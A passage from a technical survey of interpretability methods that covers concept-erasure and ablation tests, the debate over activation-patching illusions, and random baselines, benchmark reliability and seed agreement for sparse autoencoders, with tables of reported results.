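Jiang tested single-direction ablation on small networks trained from scratch. Each had four layers and 128-dimensional activations. There were five architectures: a transformer; Mamba and Mamba-2, which update a running state instead of using attention; and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Each learned three tasks, in four training runs:

- *Parity*: say whether the number of ones so far in a binary string is odd.
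- *S3*: track the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements, with six possible answers.
- *Dyck*: say how deeply the brackets are nested at each point, from 0 to 10.

After deleting one direction, Jiang trained a new probe at the same layer. In 58 of the 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. For the transformer on Dyck, both probes scored 1.000, although deleting the direction reduced the model's task accuracy by nearly a third. On Parity and S3, the deletion lowered task accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would usually count as evidence that the models did not use the information.

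Jiang then erased the target with INLP, up to a limit of 100 directions, and compared the damage with that from random subspaces of the same size. The damage is a relative loss,

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

so 0 means no loss and 1 means that the model is guessing. The probe column gives the accuracy of a new probe after the erasure, where chance is 0.5 for Parity and 0.167 for S3.

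| Task | Model | Directions | New probe | Loss from erasure | Loss from random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 100 | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| S3 | Transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
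| S3 | Mamba | 97 | 0.222 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| S3 | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| S3 | LSTM | 100 | 0.561 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| S3 | GRU | 100 | 0.349 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

In nine of the ten combinations, the model lost between 0.78 and 0.98 of its accuracy, compared with at most 0.039 for random subspaces. The models clearly depended on the erased directions, so the near-zero results from single-direction ablation were misleading.

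It is less clear whether the models needed the information itself, because the erasure was often incomplete. In all but three combinations, at least one run hit the limit before the probe fell to chance. After 100 deletions, a new probe could still read parity from the LSTM with 86% accuracy, even though the LSTM had lost nearly all of its ability to do the task. By Jiang's own argument, a large drop proves little about necessity if the target is still readable. The results are cleanest for Mamba-2, where the probes fell almost to chance and the losses were 0.97 and 0.98.

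The choice of layer also makes a large loss unsurprising. In eight of the ten combinations, Jiang erased the target from the last layer in every run. Usually only a normalisation step and a linear output layer follow, so a model has little chance of giving the right answer if no linear probe can find it there. These cases are therefore most useful as a check on the method, because the information almost certainly matters and single-direction ablation failed to detect that.

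The exception is Mamba on Parity, whose loss averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.40 across runs. In one run, INLP brought the probe down to 0.514 by removing only 23 directions, but the model still solved the task. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form. For example, if the two classes still differed in the length of their activations, the normalisation step could make that difference linearly readable again.

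### Why Dyck needs a smaller subspace

On Dyck, the erasure reached the limit of 100 directions in every combination. Deleting that many directions from a 128-dimensional space does serious damage even when they are random, so Jiang also compared the losses after erasing 32 directions in every model.

| Model | Probe directions, 32 | Random, 32 | Probe directions, 100 | Random, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
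| Transformer | 0.829 | 0.038 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Mamba | 0.564 | 0.032 | 0.699 | 0.307 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.672 | 0.010 | 0.850 | 0.354 |
| LSTM | 0.571 | 0.281 | 0.857 | 0.631 |
| GRU | 0.726 | 0.140 | 0.904 | 0.641 |

Deleting 32 probe directions lowers the first three models' performance far more than deleting 32 random ones. The difference is smaller for the LSTM and GRU. Deleting a smaller subspace makes the comparison fairer but erases less of the depth information. Even after 100 deletions, new probes predict the depth with 31–45% accuracy (chance is 9%). The Dyck results therefore show that the models rely on these particular directions, but not that they fail once the depth is unavailable.

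### Variance, ties and mismatched activations

Activations may vary so little along a probe's direction that deleting it hardly changes them. This can happen when researchers standardise the activations before training the probe, by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. To use the probe on the original activations, they divide each weight by the same standard deviation. A weight of 1 on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 becomes 100, so the direction may point mostly along coordinates that barely vary.

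Jiang compared the variance along each probe direction with the variance along random directions. The probe direction's variance was tens of times larger in most cases, but in a pretrained Mamba fine-tuned on Parity the average ratio was 1.0. Deleting that direction reduced the model's accuracy by a relative 0.02%, whereas deleting a 256-dimensional subspace at the same stage reduced it by 89%. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the ratio is below three.

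Deleting any direction with a lot of variance might hurt the model. To test this, Jiang deleted random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. The relative loss from deleting them never exceeded 0.004, so variance alone does not explain the damage caused by deleting some probe directions.

Ties in probe accuracy between layers can look like differences between training runs. On Dyck, probes reached an accuracy of exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers, so the choice of best layer was arbitrary. For Mamba, the selected layer was the third in two runs and the fourth in the other two. Deleting the probe's direction caused a drop of 0.12–0.14 at the third layer and none at the fourth. Averaging the four runs would make the model look unstable, even though only the choice of layer had changed. Jiang avoids this by using the earliest layer within half a percentage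 point of the best.

The probe and the ablation also have to act on the same vector. Mamba's code returns a block's output separately from the residual stream that entered the block, so a researcher who saves only the residual stream trains the probe one block too early. Near either end of the network, the saved vector and the correct one differed by more than 90% of their length.

### Larger models and incomplete erasure

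Jiang repeated the erasure on fine-tuned versions of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which have 768-dimensional activations, erasing at most 256 directions. On Parity, Pythia lost 0.71 of its accuracy and Mamba lost 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 when Jiang erased random subspaces. But the probe's accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs across Parity and Dyck. The losses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity.

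Jiang treats these losses as a lower bound on the loss that complete erasure would cause. But they may also include damage to other information in the deleted directions, which deleting random subspaces would not reproduce. The number of deleted directions also doesn't show how many copies of the property the model contains, because INLP may need several deletions to remove one difference between means. Repeating the Parity experiment with LEACE would reduce both problems, because LEACE changes the activation along only one dimension for a two-valued property.

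### Completeness and selectivity

A successful refit shows that the information is still there, but the model's later layers are fixed and may be unable to read it in its new form. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) raise this point against earlier criticism of erasure in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They argue that explaining a model requires knowing whether it already uses the property, not whether it could be retrained to do so. On this view, even after a successful refit, if ablating a single direction causes a large drop in performance and ablating variance-matched random directions does no damage, the model evidently depends on that direction. The refit check rules out only the further conclusion that the model cannot do the task without the property.

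Canby and colleagues measure what an intervention changed with separate *validation probes*, trained on unaltered activations. *Completeness* measures how close the validation probe's output comes to the intended one. For an intervention that should switch the property to another value, it is

completeness = 1 − TV(observed, intended)

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For an intervention that should remove the property, the intended output gives each of the k values the same probability, and the distance is multiplied by k/(k − 1) so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. If a probe for singular or plural still answers "singular" with 90% probability, the distance from 50–50 is 0.4 and the completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

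*Selectivity* here means how little the intervention changes the outputs of the validation probes for other properties. Hewitt and Liang use the same name for a different measure. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low. For instance, an intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has low reliability because it has no effect on the target.

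They tested this on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"). At the final layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation over to the opposite value, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. Nonlinear methods that adjust the activation until a probe changes its answer were less selective, at 0.37 to 0.40, though they were the most reliable up to layer 9.

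INLP's completeness could be low even if the subject's number was no longer readable. A validation probe that gave "singular" a 90% probability for every ablated sentence would have a completeness of only 0.2, although its output would contain no information about number. Canby and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Every subject in a real sentence has a number, so the probes were never trained on activations like those that erasure produces. A refitted probe is trained on such activations, so it is the better test of whether information remains. The validation probe is more useful for checking that an altered activation looks like an ordinary plural one.

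*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its method for switching a property achieved perfect completeness and was more reliable than AlterRep in most tests.

### The dormant-pathway illusion

An intervention can also change a model's behaviour through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe this problem for activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one input into another. Patching along a unit vector v replaces the activation h with

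h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

where h′ is the activation on the other input.

Their toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and outputs the sum of the three entries weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The output is x, which comes entirely from the third entry. The first entry varies with x but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose x = 1 and the other input is 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, although the patch leaves the third entry unchanged. The patch uses the difference between the two inputs' first entries to change the second entry, which is normally dormant.

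Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as one where Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". One signal the model uses is the order in which the two names first appear. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They applied it to the hidden activations of an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and to the residual stream after the same layer.

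The MLP's 3,072 hidden values feed into a 768-dimensional output, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on that output. A learned direction can therefore be split into a connected part, which can affect the output, and a disconnected part. For the residual stream, the researchers approximated the connected part using the dimensions that three important attention heads read. The table shows the reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, where a 100% reduction means no preference remained.

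| What was patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all its effect when its disconnected part is removed. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is good evidence against treating such a direction as something the MLP learned.

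In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that these directions are illusions. They point out that the direction (0, 0, 1) in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, also has a disconnected part. Patching along its connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), without rescaling that vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

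This result depends on not rescaling the connected part. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that scaling it to length 1, as the original code does, would make the apparent illusion larger. In fact, rescaling restores the full effect, and the output becomes 5. But the connected part of the supposedly illusory direction differs only in length, so that direction also passes the test with rescaling. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine direction does. The test therefore cannot distinguish the genuine direction from the supposedly illusory one in the toy network, where the output has only one dimension.

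Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. Patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They note that when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses about half of its preference in logits but behaves the same. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit measure because several components may each supply part of a signal, so one can matter without reversing the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may have been fitted only to produce that answer.

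Wu and colleagues reproduced the main results, with 70% of predictions changed through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP, and agreed that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The two groups disagree about whether an effect through a normally inactive route is misleading or a real fact about the network's structure.

### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a check that does not depend on this dispute. Let Δ be the difference between two activations and g the gradient of the output. For small changes, patching the whole activation changes the output by g·Δ. If one splits Δ into perpendicular parts Δ₁ and Δ₂, then

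g·Δ = g·Δ₁ + g·Δ₂

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction. By this approximation, the rest of GPT-2's MLP activation contributes about −55%, which combines with the learned direction's 46.7% to give −8% for the whole activation. The residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than the whole activation, 140.7% against 123.6%, but the gap is much smaller.

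Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute much of this excess to training objectives that keep rewarding a larger effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they trained a DAS direction for film-review sentiment this way, just before the output, and it had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation alongside the effect of patching any learned part of it. This comparison would flag the MLP direction in GPT-2 but not the one in the toy network, where patching either the direction or the whole activation changes the output from 1 to 5.

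## Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Ablation and patching test one direction or one small subspace at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has tens of thousands of directions, so researchers usually judge it by average scores, such as how accurately it reconstructs activations or how well a language model can describe its latents. A random baseline checks whether these scores depend on anything learned. The researcher replaces part of the SAE with random numbers, or trains an SAE on an untrained network, and computes the same score. If the baseline scores as well, a high score does not show that the SAE has found meaningful features.

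### Good reconstruction without the true features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions as the true features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. In the constant setting, each feature was active in 0.625% of activations. In the long-tailed setting, which is closer to real networks, rates ranged from about 6% down to 0.0003%.

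They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so a perfect solution was available. The types differ mainly in how they choose the active latents:

- *TopK* keeps the 20 largest on every input.
- *BatchTopK* keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, so the number can vary from one input to the next.
- *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each latent.
- *Matryoshka* trains nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones must reconstruct the activation on their own.

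In the constant setting, TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features. The other three types recovered almost none, yet their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. In the long-tailed setting, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

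In the long-tailed setting, the SAEs mainly found the most common features, and at these rates the most common 7–9% account for 50–59% of all feature activity. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance while missing many features that are rarely active, which makes the result less surprising than it may seem. The constant setting is better evidence against reconstruction as a measure, because all features in it are equally common.

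### How close random directions come

A cosine between a true feature and its nearest latent has to be compared with the best cosine that random latents would reach. The 1/√d rule describes a single random direction, while a dictionary offers thousands of chances. For one random unit vector in d dimensions, the probability of a cosine of at least t with a given feature is at most e^(−dt²/2). Among m random vectors, the expected number that reach t is therefore at most m·e^(−dt²/2). Setting this to 1 and solving for t gives

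best cosine ≈ √(2 ln m / d)

| Dimensions (d) | Directions (m) | Standard deviation of one cosine | Approximate best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,200 | 0.100 | 0.40 |
| 768 | 32,768 | 0.036 | 0.16 |
| 2,304 | 73,728 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.016 | 0.08 |

The formula slightly overestimates the average, which is about 0.35 for the first row under the exact distribution. An average similarity of 0.35 to the true features would therefore be no better than chance in the artificial data, but far above chance in a large language model.

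We can use the same numbers to see how an SAE can reconstruct activations from the wrong features. If the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of 0.35 with an activation, subtracting the activation's component along that direction removes 0.35², or about 12%, of the activation's squared length. Doing this 20 times, each time with the best direction for what is left, removes roughly 90%. An SAE chooses its latents in a single step, so it does worse than this search, but it can still reach 67% without the true features.

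### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. Their main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE. An SAE consists of an encoder, which determines when each latent is active and how strongly, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. The three baselines restrict one or the other:

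- *Frozen decoder*: the directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder trains.
- *Frozen encoder*: the pattern that each latent responds to stays random while the decoder and the activation thresholds train.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the encoder trains, and each direction may move as long as its cosine with its random start stays at 0.8 or above.

Besides explained variance, they used three common scores. For interpretability, a language model describes a latent from examples, and a second model uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate it. Half of the passages do, so guessing scores 0.5. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single most informative latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, and guessing again scores 0.5. Causal editing swaps latent values to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and averages the success of that change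 with the share of other facts left intact.

The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched start | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic start | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
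| Frozen encoder, isotropic start | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder with covariance-matched directions had the best probing score of the baselines but scored only 0.554 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder had the best editing score but scored only 0.659 on probing. The abstract does not attribute the 0.87 for interpretability to any baseline, and the main text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder.

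An edit that changed nothing would get an average editing score of about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the target fact and leave all the others intact. The strictly frozen decoders kept only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over this baseline.

At the other two sites, layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so a baseline could hardly score much lower. One frozen decoder on Llama failed to train at all, with an explained variance of zero and a probing score of 0.500, but still scored 0.485 on editing.

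Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests on every baseline at all three sites, for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Across probing and editing, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the strictly frozen baselines in 39 of 48 comparisons, but higher than the soft-frozen decoder in only 2 of 12. With three seeds each, the tests could easily miss a moderate difference. Still, the claim that random baselines match trained SAEs depends mostly on the soft-frozen decoder.

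### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder has much more freedom than its name suggests. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and u any unit vector perpendicular to it. The direction

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

has length 1 and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with r, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine with u is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that is about 29 standard deviations above zero and six times the best cosine expected among all 73,728 random directions. Since u can be almost anything, training can turn every latent a long way towards a useful feature.

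Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted range of any latent, a cosine of at least 0.8 with the latent's starting direction, is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is correct, but it only addresses whether a latent can point exactly at the feature while staying within that range. It does not rule out the latent reaching a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, which may be enough for editing.

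They also tried tighter limits. The second column below follows from geometry. If the cosine with the start is at least τ, the cosine with a chosen direction perpendicular to it can be at most √(1 − τ²).

| Minimum cosine with start | Highest cosine with a chosen direction | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
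| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing scores change little when the limit rises from 0.80 to 0.95. But a limit of 0.95 still permits a cosine of 0.31 with a chosen direction, three times the best random value. Preventing any movement lowers the editing score by a further 0.119, more than twice the drop from 0.80 to 0.95. The small movements allowed at 0.95 therefore appear to contribute substantially to the editing score.

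The baseline resembles something that happens in real training. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still close to their starting values. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may improve mainly through small adjustments to a random dictionary. In high dimensions, however, a direction can stay recognisably close to its starting value and still gain a large new component.

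### Scores that ignore the decoder

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the main quality scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. In one part of the audit, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained Gemma Scope SAE, so that every latent wrote some other latent's direction, and separately built a fully random SAE with the same L0. The probing scores here use the five most informative latents instead of one.

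| SAE | Sparse probing | Interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Trained, with shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder has no effect on sparse probing or interpretability scores, because both depend only on when each latent is active. The frozen-decoder and soft-frozen-decoder baselines let the encoder train freely, so they randomise a part of the SAE that these two scores do not measure. The frozen-encoder baseline is the relevant comparison. It scored 0.638 on sparse probing, against 0.721 for the trained SAE. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE's average score was 0.90.

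The scores differ between a trained SAE and a fully random one, but with five latents, random weights still achieved 68% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. The probe picks the most predictive latents from more than 16,000, and some random ones will correlate with the concept by luck, just as the best of many random directions has a cosine well above zero. A researcher who compared a probing score of 0.74 with 0.5 could easily mistake it for a modest success.

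### Noise and validity in SAEBench

Small differences between SAEs can also be noise. Chanin scored one SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. If s is the standard deviation of these scores, two SAEs, each evaluated once, must differ by about 3.93s to differ significantly at the 5% level. For sparse probing with one latent, s was 0.009, so the required difference was 0.035. A version with 113 datasets instead of five required a difference of only 0.004.

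Two SAEBench scores had more serious problems:

- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains probes for related classes, such as professions, removes the N latents that most damage one probe, and measures how much more that probe suffers than the others.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a probe on data where two attributes coincide, such as profession and gender. It then removes the N latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

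With N = 500, both TPP and SCR scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which, if taken at face value, would mean that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and measured how well each dictionary matched them. At the standard N = 10, TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with this match. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500, and even at N = 10 it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics.

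Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 on tasks that mixed features inside and outside the dictionary's expected range. But its scores saturated on single-feature tasks with 16 latents, where nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 even though their similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Interpretability and causal editing have not been validated this way because they need natural language, which the artificial data do not contain.

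### SAEs trained on random transformers

Freezing part of an SAE tests what the SAE learned, while randomising the transformer tests whether a score reflects what the transformer learned, as with the randomised networks in the probing studies. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. One version had the model's weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without replacing the token embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

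They scored 100 latents per SAE by having a language model use each latent's description to judge whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it. In Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control was near chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar. The random versions fell further behind in the smaller models, which agrees with an earlier study that found a clear gap in one-layer transformers. Another found a large gap in models trained on chess.

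A random transformer can produce describable latents because its input already has structure. Suppose an embedding is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can still find them. The noise control removes this structure by giving a token a different embedding each time it occurs. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

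One measure did separate the models. For each latent, let pᵢ be the share of its total activation that falls on token i, among the examples that activate it most. The entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 2 bits if it responds equally to four. In the trained models, average entropy rose through the layers. In the random models it generally stayed lower and did not rise in this way, which means that most latents responded to one or a few tokens. A latent from one random model, for example, was active on "Christian" both in the name Hans Christian Andersen and in a phrase about religious leaders. Describing such a latent is easy, and the description predicts its activity well, but it requires only that the network keep different tokens apart.

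Entropy has to be combined with interpretability to be a useful signal of meaning, because the noise control had consistently high entropy. In the random models, latents that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained model had a group of latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, and averaging over all latents hides this group.

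### Agreement between training seeds

If an SAE finds the features a network really uses, training it again from a different random start should produce the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this by training SAEs that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

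By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE. Random directions would reach cosines of only about 0.16 in Pythia and 0.08 in Llama, so chance cannot explain the shared latents.

The chance level matters more in studies that report an average similarity. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu averaged each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent from another seed. Liu derived the chance level for random dictionaries with an argument like the one behind the formula above, and the predictions were within 0.03% of simulated values. The average reached 0.73, or 2.44 times chance, in a small arithmetic transformer with 128 dimensions, and 4.3 to 4.7 times chance in Pythia-410M.

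These multiples are not comparable between models. In the small transformer, chance is about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries, which score 1, would reach only 3.3 times chance. A better measure for comparison is how far a score has moved from chance toward perfect agreement. A score of 0.73 in this model covers about 61% of that distance.

The chance level also shows when training has stopped too soon. In Liu's small transformer, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports runs in which reconstruction seemed to have converged but decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the random level. Comparing seeds at that point would greatly understate how much they can agree.

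A random baseline must use the same matching procedure as the trained dictionaries. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, matches two random dictionaries of the same size in the same way as the trained ones. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) searches several candidates for each latent's counterpart, so its baseline runs the same search over an equal number of random candidates. Otherwise the trained dictionaries would have more chances to match than the random ones.

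Even a correctly matched random dictionary can be the wrong baseline for comparing two SAEs that started from the same seed, because their directions can remain similar without the SAEs having learned anything in common. If each direction keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and otherwise moves in an unrelated way, the two final directions will have a cosine of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Paulo and Belrose report that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and suspect that this affected a study that matched latents between layers.

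Activations that vary more in some directions than in others also raise the chance level. If all directions lay in a 100-dimensional subspace of Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, the highest cosine among 3,200 random directions would rise from about 0.08 to 0.40. A random dictionary with the covariance of real activations, like the one in the frozen-decoder experiment, would be a stricter baseline than an isotropic one.

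Comparing latents' activity avoids some of these problems. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) checks both whether matched latents have similar directions and whether they respond to the same images. It ranks the tested methods in the same order whether it pairs latents by direction or by activity.

A latent with low agreement across runs can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, but the matched latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. Shared latents were more interpretable on average, but each run missed some interpretable latents that another run found. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should report agreement alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and show that agreement scores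 of about 0.80 are achievable.

### Weak metrics and meaningless features

When an SAE ties with a random baseline, the tie shows that the metric can't distinguish the two. For example, the interpretability score stays at 0.790 when Chanin shuffles the decoder, so it doesn't depend on the decoder's directions and can't be evidence for or against them. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs, and Heap and colleagues likewise do not conclude that SAEs on trained models lack meaningful features.

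Showing that the features themselves are wrong requires a measure that separates good dictionaries from bad ones. Recovery of known features is such a measure, but the same SAE types can score differently depending on the setup. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the average similarity to the true features was between 0.31 and 0.50 for BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Chanin used the benchmark's recommended settings, and the SAEs, including those three types, scored 0.56 to 0.79. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because Chanin averaged only over matched pairs and so left out features for which the dictionary had no room.

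On real activations, causal editing is the most informative of the three scores because it responds to damage in the decoder. In layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.720, while an SAE with the same kind of random start but a strictly frozen decoder scored 0.562. This gap is statistically significant and is evidence that the learned directions contribute something in that layer that random ones do not. Judging how good 0.720 is requires knowing the best achievable score, which researchers can estimate with a dictionary built from labelled examples.

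## Upper bounds on what a probe or feature set could score

A random baseline gives the floor for a score, but judging how good the score is also requires a ceiling, the best score any method could reach under the same conditions. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. If no method could beat 0.72, the probe achieves nearly all of the possible improvement over guessing, but if another method reaches 0.99, it achieves less than half.

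### The normalised score

The usual way to combine a floor and a ceiling is

normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This ratio is 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling. In the example, it is 0.20/0.22 = 0.91 with the lower ceiling and 0.20/0.49 = 0.41 with the higher one.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the denominator the headroom. Its floor is what a chosen set of simple inputs can predict, and its ceiling is what the full input can predict. The network computes its activations from the input, so a probe can exceed the ceiling only by chance.

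Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. The right weight for each study depends on how much the true effects vary between studies, which the model has to infer. Garg probed the activations for a quantity that depends on these weights. When the individual studies were noisier than in training, the probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because noisier studies provide less information about how much the true effects vary. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The normalised score, which measures where the probe's R² lies between the floor and the ceiling, went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the drop in R² does not show that the representation got worse.

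The activations therefore kept their share of the available information, but the model's prediction error rose from within 3% of an ideal estimator's error to more than twice that error.

### Narrow ranges and uncertain ceilings

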